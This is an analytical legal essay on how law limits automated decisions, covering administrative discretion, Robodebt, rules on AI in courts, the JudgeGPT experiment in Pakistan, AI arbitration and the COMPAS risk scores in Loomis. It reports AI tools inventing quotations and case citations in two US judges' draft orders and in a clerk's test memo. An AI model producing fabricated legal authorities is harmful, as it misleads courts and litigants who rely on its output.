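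In Finland, an official could read the letter and decide to waive half, and the system would then calculate the remaining €600 and send the notice. This works only if the official really decides. If the official simply accepts the machine's score, the score itself may count as the automated decision under EU law, as the Court of Justice held in 2023 in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA.

In Sweden the system could also decide on the waiver, but it would have to consider what Anna wrote and give reasons. A program that rejected every letter would break those duties. In France her request could not get a fully automated answer because her operation is health data, though a request from a neighbour who had lost a job without falling ill could. The GDPR also restricts automated decisions based on health data in the other countries, unless the person consents or a law serving a substantial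 public interest allows them.

### Three ways round the line

An agency can remove its own discretion by writing guidelines. The town might instruct its staff to waive the whole debt if a household has an income below €1,200 and owes less than €2,000, and otherwise to reclaim everything. Ludwigs and Velling accept that guidelines can leave only one lawful outcome, so that the decision in substance involves no discretion, and that section 35a then permits automation. So although an agency can't authorise automation through an internal guideline, it can use one to remove the main obstacle once the legislature has given permission.

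The weakness of this method is that legislatures grant discretion partly for cases that nobody anticipated. Suppose Anna now lives on €1,250 a month but spends €300 on care for her mother. Under the guideline, she must repay everything, whereas an official might see that she is worse off than someone with €1,190 and no such costs. A monograph published by Duncker & Humblot proposes a compromise in which automation is lawful despite discretion until special circumstances of the individual case may need consideration. This is sensible, but the system then has to recognise which cases might be special, and a free-text box helps only people who know what to write in it.

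The facts of a case can also leave only one lawful outcome, which German lawyers describe as discretion shrinking to zero. If repayment would cost Anna her home within weeks, a court might hold that the town has to waive the debt in full. But the town can establish that this is the only lawful outcome only by weighing her circumstances, and the law reserves that work for an official. Ludwigs and Velling therefore allow automation where general reasons settle the outcome, but not where the peculiarities of one case do. Their objection to automating the second kind of case is mainly technical, because they think an algorithm cannot currently make that assessment.

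Finally, the legislature can change the law. More specific statutes override Section 35a, so Ludwigs and Velling regard its ban on automating discretion as only a warning to lawmakers, who are still bound by the constitution. A statute could allow a computer to exercise discretion. Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 already regulates fully automated procedures without excluding discretion, though it requires authorities to check their systems regularly. A statute could also abolish the discretion, for example by replacing "may waive" with "shall waive half if income is below €1,200".

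The German government (Bundesregierung) promises in its administrative reform programme, *Modernisierungsagenda für Staat und Verwaltung (Bund)* (2025), to draft new rules so that they allow automation from the start. It also mentions "Law as Code", which means writing legislation in a form that software can execute. It plans to amend the Administrative Procedure Act to make AI easier to use, including by adding a legal basis for fully automated decisions. Section 35a of the Act already recognises such decisions, so the government presumably wants something broader.

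Parliament amended the Act in May 2026 but left section 35a unchanged. The changes in Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), the committee's report on the bill, concern matters such as electronic communication, evidence and deadlines. Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026) records that the Bundestag adopted the bill with the committee's changes on May 21.

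Changing the statute is the most open of the three methods, since parliament votes in public and anyone can read the new threshold. It can also make decisions fairer, because two officials with discretion might treat two people in Anna's position differently. But its results are the hardest to correct in an individual case. An official can depart from a guideline when the facts call for it, but cannot waive a debt that the statute orders the town to collect.

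### Whether the line is about ability or answerability

The finance committee's remark about a human act of will could mean that machines are unable to exercise discretion, or that they shouldn't because somebody has to answer for the choice. Ludwigs and Velling lean towards the first reading. They argue that the exclusion reflects the insight that automated systems are not suited, at least so far, to doing justice in the individual case. In 2023, they wrote that German administration had not yet reached the stage of self-learning algorithms.

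Language models have weakened that argument. A current model can read Anna's letter, request the document she forgot to enclose, compare her case with earlier ones and draft reasons that an official might sign. It will make mistakes, but so do officials with heavy caseloads. If the limit on automation depends on what machines cannot do, it should change whenever they improve, and it may already be wrong for waivers like Anna's.

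The argument from answerability is older. In 1959 the German lawyer Karl Zeidler doubted that a machine's output could be an act of public authority, because he thought such an act required a human will. Hans Peter Bull replied in 1964 that the will lay in the officials' decision to hand the procedure to the machine. Bull's reply works well for the income thresholds, because whoever approves that program knows that an income of €1,600 will produce a supplement of €200 and has in effect decided every such case in advance.

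It works less well for the waiver. If the town lets a language model answer Anna's letter, the head of the office has approved a tool without knowing what it will decide about her. According to the notes to the Austrian draft, an official's approval of a rule-based program can be enough to trace each decision back to the authority's will, but this does not automatically hold for machine learning. The French ban on self-revising algorithms rests on a similar concern. A language model that stays fixed after its release may escape that ban because it does not revise its own rules, but the authority would still struggle to explain in detail how the model reached its answer.

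A good objection to this is that a minister already answers for thousands of officials without knowing what each of them will decide, and could answer for a model in the same way. Part of the reply is that a superior can ask the official who decided Anna's case to explain the decision, and can discipline that official for ignoring her letter. But an agency could meet much of this concern without a human decider if it could reconstruct each of the model's decisions, defend it in court and compensate people for errors.

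Answerability is still the better basis for limiting automation, because it explains why a computer can apply a fixed tariff without an official but can't yet apply a hardship clause that way. However, the limit then depends on what agencies can explain, which raises the question of whether an agency is bound by what its computer sends out.

### A letter that nobody had decided to send

The Federal Court of Australia had to answer that question on appeal in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, which the tax commissioner "may" do in certain cases, such as when special circumstances make it fair and reasonable.

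An officer named Ian Celantano discussed the debt with Pintarich, typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and had the letter sent without reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, including interest, by January 30, 2015. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from a bank, and paid on time. The office later told him it had issued the letter in error, and in May 2016 it cancelled only part of the interest.

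Pintarich argued that the letter was a decision to cancel the interest, and that the office could not decide again. All three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the payment would settle the whole debt. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that there had been no decision. They reasoned that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such a situation unlikely to arise often.

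Justice Kerr, dissenting, wrote that the usual expectation of a human mental process might be becoming "an artefact of the past", since computers already made decisions in bulk for several government departments. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. On his view, Celantano was like an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it unread. If an agency could disown such letters by pointing to what its officer had privately thought, nobody could rely on them. Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare as officials came to depend more on automated systems.

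Kerr's argument is more persuasive. The majority's test looks like a strong reservation because it requires a human mind to make the decision, but here it protected the tax office from its own letter and left the taxpayer to pay the bill. Austria's Constitutional Court avoided this problem in 1987 by holding that the constitution does not require an official decision to be traceable to a particular person's thoughts, as long as the authority named in the decision caused it and had a determining influence on the process. A legislature could still require humans to exercise discretion while barring an agency from using its own breach of that requirement against someone who relied on the result.

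Parliament can also provide by statute that a computer program's decision counts as the agency's own, as in Australia's Business Names Registration Act of 2011, which Kerr cited. The majority's test therefore matters most where no such provision exists.

### Robodebt

Australia's worst failure of automation, the Robodebt scheme of 2015 to 2019, had little to do with discretion. The government compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If the two differed and the recipient did not supply other evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year, even though benefits depended on income in each fortnight. For example, a student might have earned A$13,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six, when she earned nothing. Averaging would have assigned her A$500 of income in every fortnight, including those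 for which she had correctly reported zero, and so produced a debt she did not owe.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on such averaging was unlawful. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it said the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from some 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

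A ban on automating discretion would not have prevented this. Working out what a recipient earned and was owed involves no choice between lawful outcomes, so section 35a would let a legislature automate it. The government got the facts wrong, and it wrongly believed that it could lawfully assume them. Australian law did allow officials to waive debts in special circumstances, but a waiver is a poor remedy for people who owe nothing. The German duty to consider individual facts that the system would miss addresses the problem more directly, though it too mainly helps people who respond.

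In July 2023, the royal commission into Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with clear routes to review, and a body to monitor and audit those decisions. The government accepted these proposals, at least in principle, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework between November 2024 and January 2025. A narrower change has already passed and takes effect on December 10, 2026. It requires organisations and agencies covered by the Privacy Act to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information.

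## What the law reserves to judges, and how courts use AI

People put up with automated fines and tax notices partly because they can challenge them in court, where they assume a human judge will be there to notice what the computer missed. Constitutions usually imply that judges must be human without stating it. Since 2022 the EU and several countries have adopted more explicit texts on AI in court, but these protect different parts of a judge's work, and few give litigants a remedy if the judge ignores them.

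### Whether constitutions require a human judge

The German Basic Law does not explicitly require judges to be human. Article 92 gives judicial power to "the judges", and Article 97 makes them independent and subject only to the law. Article 101 guarantees everyone their lawful judge, meaning the one assigned to the case in advance under general rules. In *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal*, Spoenle (2026) calls it "highly questionable" under Articles 92 and 97 to let a machine take over judicial functions.

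The text of the Basic Law supports the stronger conclusion. Article 97 protects permanently appointed judges from being dismissed, suspended or transferred against their will, except by a court decision on grounds set by law. These protections make sense only for someone with a career to lose. The federal statute on judges also requires them to be German citizens with legal training. Parliament could change that statute by an ordinary majority, though, and the Federal Constitutional Court has not had to decide whether the Basic Law would prohibit such a change.

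Article 101 raises a harder question, because the lawful judge might sign a ruling that software wrote. The right judge would formally have ruled, but the litigant could argue that the software decided the case. Judges have long relied on assistants' drafts, so the argument would depend on how much of the work the judge did, and the Basic Law sets no minimum.

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law" in civil disputes and criminal cases. The European Court of Human Rights has traditionally defined a tribunal by its function, which is to decide matters within its competence by applying legal rules and following a set procedure. Software could arguably do that. But in 2020, in a case about an irregularly appointed judge in Iceland, the Court added that a tribunal must consist of judges selected on merit,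 which includes both technical competence and moral integrity. It is hard to see how a program could have moral integrity, though the Court was thinking about political appointments and has never ruled on a machine judge.

Even if a tribunal must be human, Article 6 does not require a human to make the first decision. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984) the Court accepted that an administrative authority may punish minor traffic offences if the accused can then take the case to a proper tribunal. By the same reasoning, a state might let software decide parking disputes if it offered a full rehearing before a judge. A human decision would then be guaranteed only to people who sought review, and most people never do.

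In Germany, a creditor can apply to a court for a payment order on an unpaid debt. The court may process the application by machine and issue the order without anyone examining whether the debt exists. If the debtor objects within two weeks, the dispute can go to a judge. Otherwise, the creditor can obtain an enforcement order, which has the effect of a default judgment, without a judge considering the merits. The usual justification is that the procedure settles only uncontested claims, but a debtor may fail to object because they are ill or do not understand the form.

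### Six rules on AI in court

The EU's AI Act regulates the tools that courts use more than it regulates judges. Annex III lists as high-risk any system intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. It also covers similar systems in arbitration and mediation. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, but systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks are exempt. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed these duties from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The sentence people usually quote, that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", is in Recital 61, which is not binding.

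Italy has the most explicit statute. Article 15 of Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and what order to make. It covers the steps that lead to a ruling as well as the ruling itself, but it does not mention writing, so a judge who has settled these points could apparently let a program draft the reasons. This is risky because judges sometimes discover only while writing that their reasons do not hold up.

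In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions that bar AI from deciding cases in place of judges, however far the technology advances. Judges may use AI results only as a reference, remain responsible for their rulings, and may decline to use the tools or stop using them at any time. But the opinions also allow courts to consult AI results when supervising judges. A judge who departs from what the system found in similar cases may therefore have to justify the departure to a superior, which would weaken the right to ignore the system.

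Brazil has one of the highest litigation rates in the world, and its courts are building their own generative AI. Resolution 615/2025 of the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, prohibits using language models to decide cases without the judge's guidance, verification and review. It treats AI drafting as low-risk if the judge gives the instructions, especially on the merits, and finalises the text. It classes systems that reach conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts as high-risk, so they are allowed but monitored more closely. Judges may choose whether to mention in a ruling that AI helped to write it.

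Colombia's rule came from a case in which a mother asked for her autistic son to be exempt from fees for medical treatment. In January 2023 an appeal judge in Cartagena ruled for the family and included ChatGPT's answers to his questions in the ruling. The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in ruling T-323 of 2024 and held that AI must not replace a judge in interpreting facts, weighing evidence, reasoning or deciding, because that would violate due process. It found no violation here because the judge had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot.

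France has the oldest of these rules. Its 1978 data protection act already contained a version, which is now in Article 47. When a court assesses a person's conduct, it may not base its decision on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. This is stricter than a ban on decisions based "solely" on automation, since a French judge may not use such a profile as even a partial basis. The rule is also much narrower, since it does not stop a judge from, for example, asking a language model what a lease means.

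The table shows which steps each rule reserves. An entry of "judge" means that AI may help but may not settle the matter.

| Rule | Finding facts | Reading the law | Giving reasons | Making the ruling | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Recital 61 and Annex III | AI may assist | AI may assist | Not mentioned | Human | No remedy under the recital; possible fines if a high-risk system breaks the Act |
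| Italy: Article 15 | Judge | Judge | Not mentioned | Judge | No specific penalty; ordinary appeal or discipline |
| China: 2022 opinions | AI as a reference | AI as a reference | AI may help to draft | Judge | No remedy for litigants in the opinions; the judge answers for errors |
| Brazil: Resolution 615 | Judge must verify | Judge must verify | AI may draft on the judge's instructions | Judge | Oversight of systems and judges; the ruling is not automatically void |
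| Colombia: T-323 | Judge | Judge | Judge | Judge | Violation of due process, so a higher court can set the ruling aside |
| France: Article 47 | No personality profile when assessing conduct | Not covered | Not covered | May not rest on such a profile | Ordinary appeal for legal error |

The Colombian ruling is the most useful to litigants because it links the role reserved to judges to a right that litigants can enforce. But its test depends on whether the judge reached a decision before using the chatbot, which usually only the judge knows. The Cartagena judge's use of ChatGPT became known because he disclosed it.

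### A signature is easier to check than a decision

None of these rules puts much emphasis on the signature, because procedural codes already require one. In Italy, parties cannot raise most defects in a civil judgment after the appeal deadline, but they can still raise a missing signature. The code makes no such exception for a judge who signed without thinking about the case. That exception would be hard to enforce, since judges in many countries must keep their deliberations secret. German judges may not disclose how they deliberated or voted, even after they leave office.

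A judge may be immune from a lawsuit even if a litigant alleges that she let AI make the whole decision. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* describes a Nevada case in which a man named Phillips made this claim against a state judge. Judges are normally immune from such suits, but Phillips argued that immunity did not apply because a ruling without any human judgment was not the act of a judge. In 2026, federal judge Gloria Navarro rejected that argument, finding that producing a decision in a pending case is clearly a judicial act, which was enough for immunity. She did not decide whether the state judge had used AI, or whether the law would have allowed it.

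This is almost the reverse of the Australian tax case *Pintarich*, where the majority held that a decision requires a mental process. Navarro considered only the kind of act, not the judge's mental process. Her approach is sensible for immunity, because otherwise any losing party could sue a judge and demand to know how the ruling was made. Immunity also doesn't prevent an appeal. But an appeal court would normally ask whether the ruling was legally wrong, so a correct ruling that no human had considered would probably survive.

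England and Wales hold judges personally responsible for all material produced in their name. UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025) quotes Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, on this rule. The rule gives judges a reason to check what they sign, but it doesn't require them to make the decision themselves, since a person can be responsible for work that somebody else did.

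### The American orders of 2025

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew or replaced orders after lawyers in the cases noticed serious errors. Julien Neals in New Jersey had issued an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit, and Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes. According to *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026), one of the rulings attributed invented quotations to the defendants and described motions to dismiss as denied when courts had granted them.

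Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges for an explanation. Neals said an intern in his chambers had used ChatGPT without permission, and Wingate said one of his law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out without the usual checks.

The errors do not show that AI decided either case, since each judge may have settled the outcome before anyone drafted the order. But both orders went out under a judge's name without a proper check of the reasons. Invented quotations make such failures unusually easy to catch. A draft with real citations and a weak argument would have attracted less attention. As models invent fewer cases, lawyers will lose this way of discovering that a judge did not read an order closely.

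In July 2025, the federal judiciary issued interim guidance that, according to Ho and Martin, cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI. The guidance is not public, so litigants cannot check which functions count as core.

### What judges report about their own use

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges, 112 of whom replied. Of those who replied, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was by far the most common use, at 30%.

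Five judges said they used AI to "inform decisions", and two said they used it to "make decisions". The survey did not define either phrase, so the two judges might have meant anything from scheduling a hearing to deciding a case. The figure of five is almost certainly too low, because a judge who asks an AI tool which precedents apply is using it to inform a decision, even if the judge doesn't describe it that way. Fifteen respondents reported using particular AI tools but said elsewhere in the survey that they did not use AI in their work.

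Some judges told the researchers that they weren't sure whether their clerks used AI. About a fifth of judges formally prohibited it in chambers, a third permitted it, and nearly a quarter had no official policy. One judge's clerk wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked AI to write one too. Ten of the eleven cases the AI cited were fake.

Judges with strong views may have been more likely to reply to the survey, and judges who rely heavily on AI have reasons not to admit it. Only six appeal judges took part, so the survey provides almost no evidence about the courts that set most precedents. It is reasonable evidence that few American federal judges were openly letting AI decide their cases at the end of 2025, but weak evidence about how much AI shapes the research and memos that judges read before ruling.

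### The Pakistani experiment

For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with Pakistan's judicial academy to build an assistant called JudgeGPT and recorded what judges asked it. These records are better evidence than judges' own accounts. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and 2.26 million cases were pending in 2024. JudgeGPT combined OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a library of about 128,000 Pakistani rulings and 943 statutes. For each question, it retrieved the ten most relevant passages and cited them in its answer.

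The experiment covered 1,559 trial judges in 118 district courts, about half of the country's trial judges. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and six 90-minute lectures on using it, including how to check its answers.
- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges took the general course without getting JudgeGPT.

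The specific training greatly increased judges' use of AI. Judges who received it logged in about 56 more times and sent 212 more prompts than the group with no access. Those with access and the general course logged in only about 10 more times and sent 25 more prompts than that group.

Official records do not cover individual judges, so the researchers compared districts to see whether courts resolved more cases. In the median district, about 20% of judges belonged to the first group to receive JudgeGPT and the specific training, in spring 2024. The researchers estimate that this level of exposure led to 1,848 more resolved cases per year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. The appeal rate fell by less than 1% of its average, but the evidence for that fall is weak. They also estimate that courts saved $38.50 for every dollar spent, compared with hiring more judges.

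The increase in resolved cases looks surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges, starting with average caseloads, produced all of a 6.3% increase, each must have resolved about 30% more cases. Yet they sent only around 200 prompts each in the first 40 weeks, when the average participant would have decided roughly 1,000 cases. A few prompts could save time on many similar cases, and colleagues may have copied useful templates. But the comparison covers only one year-end after the first judges got access, and it doesn't use the control group, whose course began in 2025. Judges also volunteered for the programme, so a district's exposure depended partly on how many signed up. Districts with high and low exposure looked similar beforehand, which makes a real effect plausible, but its size is uncertain.

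The quality of rulings did not visibly decline. A language model compared rulings that the same judge had written before and after the course. It rated the later ruling better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and the specific training, against 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who rated a sample agreed with the model's ratings about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. But the judges had submitted these rulings themselves as coursework, so the rulings may not have been typical.

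In nearly 60% of the prompts in the chat logs, judges asked JudgeGPT for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, they seemed to have already decided the matter and wanted the text written or edited. In another fifth, they gave it a substantial part of the work, such as assessing the right decision, producing the reasoning or drafting an order with little guidance. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a family business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" The specific training led judges to use JudgeGPT more for editing and summarising and less for open legal questions, where mistakes are harder to spot.

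A fifth of 200 prompts is about 40 per judge. Even if each had settled a different case, they would account for only about 4% of the cases the average judge decided in the period, so JudgeGPT cannot have replaced judges on any large scale.

The experiment still cannot show who decided the cases in which judges used JudgeGPT. The logs record what judges asked, but not what they did with the answers. The judge who asked about the brothers may have been testing a conclusion already reached. A harmless-looking request for information could also settle a case. Another judge asked whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit, and anyone who simply followed the answer would have let the tool decide a point of law. The researchers did not measure how often judges rejected the tool's suggestions or whether it changed who won, and higher courts' reversals will not be known for years.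 Judges could also use other AI tools. In the group without access to JudgeGPT, 55% described themselves as frequent users of generative AI, and nobody has the logs of those conversations.

The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* says that GPT-4 predates today's reasoning models and that newer models should bring larger gains. Larger gains would give judges more reason to delegate.

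### The work before the ruling

AI tools can make many of the choices behind a ruling even when a judge makes every final decision. In *Invisible Judgments*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, describes a ruling as the product of many earlier "micro-judgments", such as which filing to read first, how to frame the issue and which facts deserve attention. She warns that current AI tools make these choices in seconds and present only a polished answer. She considers this far more dangerous than invented citations.

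Los Angeles County is testing a tool that helps judges write tentative rulings. The head of the company behind it compares it to a sous chef, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, objects that a tentative ruling, even one written by a human clerk, greatly influences judges who have not yet formed their own view. *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026) reports that California judges are testing an AI assistant without telling the parties whether it is reviewing their case, so litigants may have no chance to raise this objection.

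Hochman's objection applies to drafts written by humans too, so it supports changing the order of work rather than banning only AI. Dominguez Braswell suggests that a system should prompt judges to frame the issue before it offers anything, record their first inclination, and show it to them again later. This would fit the Colombian test well, because it would create evidence that the judge had a view before seeing the system's output. But she wants those records to be as confidential as a judge's notes, so litigants could not use them.

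The Stuttgart Court of Appeal reversed the usual order by having judges define the groups of cases first. Thousands of car owners had sued manufacturers over software that hid diesel emissions. The court's assistant, OLGA, searches each file for facts the judges chose, such as the engine type, price and mileage. Suppose an owner paid €30,000 for a car, has had €19,000 worth of use from it, and the car is still worth €12,000. The total of €31,000 exceeds the price, so no compensation remains. Spoenle explains that the court can then reject the appeal without an oral hearing, using a standard text that the judges have agreed and OLGA has filled in. Judges can trace every figure back to the file. Of more than 28,000 appeals, fewer than 5,000 were left in autumn 2025.

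Spoenle insists that judges decide every case, and this is a fair description of OLGA. The judges know what result their formula will produce, as officials do when they approve a fixed tariff. In each case they only have to check that it belongs in the group, though a tired judge on the two-hundredth file may miss an owner whose situation differs. A language model that drafts a tentative ruling from the briefs is different, because the judge has not settled the reasoning in advance.

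### Small claims

As of December 2026, no country is known to let AI give final judgments in contested small claims. The best-known supposed example dates from 2019, when media wrongly reported that Estonia was building a "robot judge" for small claims. The government later explained that it had no such project. In July 2026 Abu Dhabi announced a judicial AI platform. *В ОАЭ запустят первый в мире судебный ИИ* (Erin, 2026) presents it as the world's first judicial AI, but the authorities say it will work under human control.

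English judges have come closest to endorsing the use of AI to decide cases. *Judge Says AI Could Be Used To Decide Simple Cases* (Janes, 2026) reports that High Court judge Joanna Smith told a conference in June 2026 that there was "definitely scope" for AI to decide straightforward cases such as parking disputes. Official policy is more cautious, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from October 2026, commits the courts to adopting AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making".

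Parking disputes are a reasonable place for courts to start using AI, since the sums are small and a time and a photograph often establish the facts. But a case usually stops being straightforward when the driver explains that the machine was broken or that a passenger had collapsed, so courts would have the same difficulty as benefit offices in recognising which cases need a person.

### Arbitration and consent

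Private arbitration may go further than the courts in using AI. Parties to a contract can agree to have an arbitrator settle their disputes, and courts in most countries will enforce the result. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises a lecture in which the law professor Eric Posner suggested that AI might spread first in arbitration, citing a platform developed by the American Arbitration Association.

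The association launched its AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties agree to have decided on documents alone. Both sides must opt in to using it. The system summarises their claims, lets them check the summary, analyses the evidence and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary, and issues the final award. This final award is the one with legal effect, but the arbitrator joins the case only after the system has proposed a winner. The service is cheaper partly because the arbitrator spends less time on the file, so a more thorough review saves the parties less.

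Whether the parties could do without a human arbitrator depends on the country. In France, only a natural person may arbitrate a domestic dispute, and online arbitration services may not rely solely on automated processing of personal data. The US Federal Arbitration Act does not specify that an arbitrator must be human, which leaves the question open. If an American court enforced an award made by AI alone, it would review the award only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or bias, and not for ordinary legal mistakes, so the state would be enforcing a decision whose merits no human had considered.

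There is a good argument for allowing this. Two companies may settle a dispute on any terms they like, or toss a coin, so it is hard to see why they may not agree to follow a program. Even where arbitration law requires a human, they could agree by contract to accept the program's valuation of a defect, and either could sue for breach if the other refused to pay. Posner objects that in a close case he wants a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it". That is a strong reason to require a human in public courts, whose rulings guide other people, but a weaker one in a private dispute about a roof.

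The argument covers only what the parties are free to give up. They cannot agree on whether one of them committed a crime, or bind a neighbour who did not sign. The parties must also consent freely. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights held that the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had not freely given up her rights under Article 6, because she had to accept arbitration to compete professionally. The arbitration therefore had to meet the standards of a fair trial. The same reasoning could protect an employee or a bank customer whose standard contract sends every dispute to an AI arbitrator. They might have no comparable protection in the United States, where courts routinely enforce arbitration clauses in standard contracts.

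## Sentencing, bail and parole

Criminal defendants, unlike the parties to an arbitration, do not agree to the procedure that decides their case. Judges and parole boards decide whether they are imprisoned, but in the United States these officials often see a statistical prediction of whether the person will reoffend. They have used such predictions long enough for researchers to measure their effect.

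### How a risk score reaches the judge

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) shortly after an arrest, when a judge decides whether to release the person or demand cash bail. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe its nine inputs, which are the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history. The score reaches the judge in four steps:

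1. Researchers estimated from past cases how strongly each input predicts trouble, and apparently rounded the results to whole points.
2. For each new arrest, the points produce a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new offence, and a yes-or-no flag for violence.
3. A formula that each jurisdiction sets for itself turns the scores into a recommendation, such as release without bail.
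4. The judge receives a printout with the scores, the inputs and the recommendation.

The third step requires a value judgment about how much risk justifies keeping a person in jail. Officials make that choice in advance, as they do with the weights in organ allocation, and the judge sees only the result.

COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant), uses the offender's criminal file and an interview to rate the risks of pretrial misconduct, reoffending and violent reoffending, each from 1 to 10. The company treats the weights it gives to different factors as a trade secret.

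Neither tool is very accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools, including these two. The review measured how often a person who got into trouble had a higher score than one who did not. The results ranged from 64% to 73%, where guessing would give 50%. Most of these tools are simple points systems. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found more advanced machine learning in use only at Pennsylvania's parole board.

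### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included high COMPAS scores in all three categories and a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The trial judge nevertheless mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

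Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected each of his three arguments:

- He could not check the scores' accuracy because the method was secret. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, and could argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong.
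- The scores described groups of offenders, while he was entitled to an individual sentence. The court agreed that this would be a problem if a score decided the matter, but considered it useful as one factor among several.
- COMPAS took his gender into account. The court held that this made predictions more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

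The first reply is weak because Loomis could confirm that the form correctly recorded twelve earlier arrests, but he could not dispute how much they should add to his score.

The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report containing the scores must warn the judge that:

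- the company keeps the method secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- COMPAS was designed for the prison service's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

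These restrictions are hard to reconcile with what the court allowed. Judges may use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, so an offender denied diversion because of a high score goes to prison partly because of that score. The trial judge had cited the scores as a reason to rule out probation. The Supreme Court accepted this largely because he said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without them. Like Colombia's test for judges who use chatbots, this approach relies on the judge's own account, and a judge defending a sentence has good reason to say the software made no difference.

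Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, though this distinction is hard to apply to a judge's thinking. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She complained that the Supreme Court had refused to let Northpointe submit a brief explaining COMPAS, even though the court did not understand the tool.

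### Virginia's statute and tools that suggest sentences

Virginia's House Bill 1642, in force since July 1, 2025, covers more decisions than *Loomis* but requires less of the person who makes them. Under the Code of Virginia (2025), the judicial officer or other person responsible must make all decisions about matters such as pretrial release, prosecution, sentencing and parole, and none may be made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Defendants may challenge the use of an AI recommendation in any way the law already permits.

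The Virginia General Assembly dropped stronger wording from earlier versions of the bill. One draft defined human oversight as a qualified person reviewing and approving the tool's output. Another said a recommendation could not be the "sole basis" for a decision, and the bill tracker Plural Policy's summary, *HB 1642* (2025), still describes the law that way. The enacted text contains neither phrase. The sponsor, Cliff Hayes, wanted to prevent "over-reliance" on AI, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025). But a judge who followed every recommendation would apparently comply, unless a court read "made by" as requiring independent thought. Unlike a Wisconsin judge with a COMPAS report, a Virginia judge does not have to name other factors that support the result.

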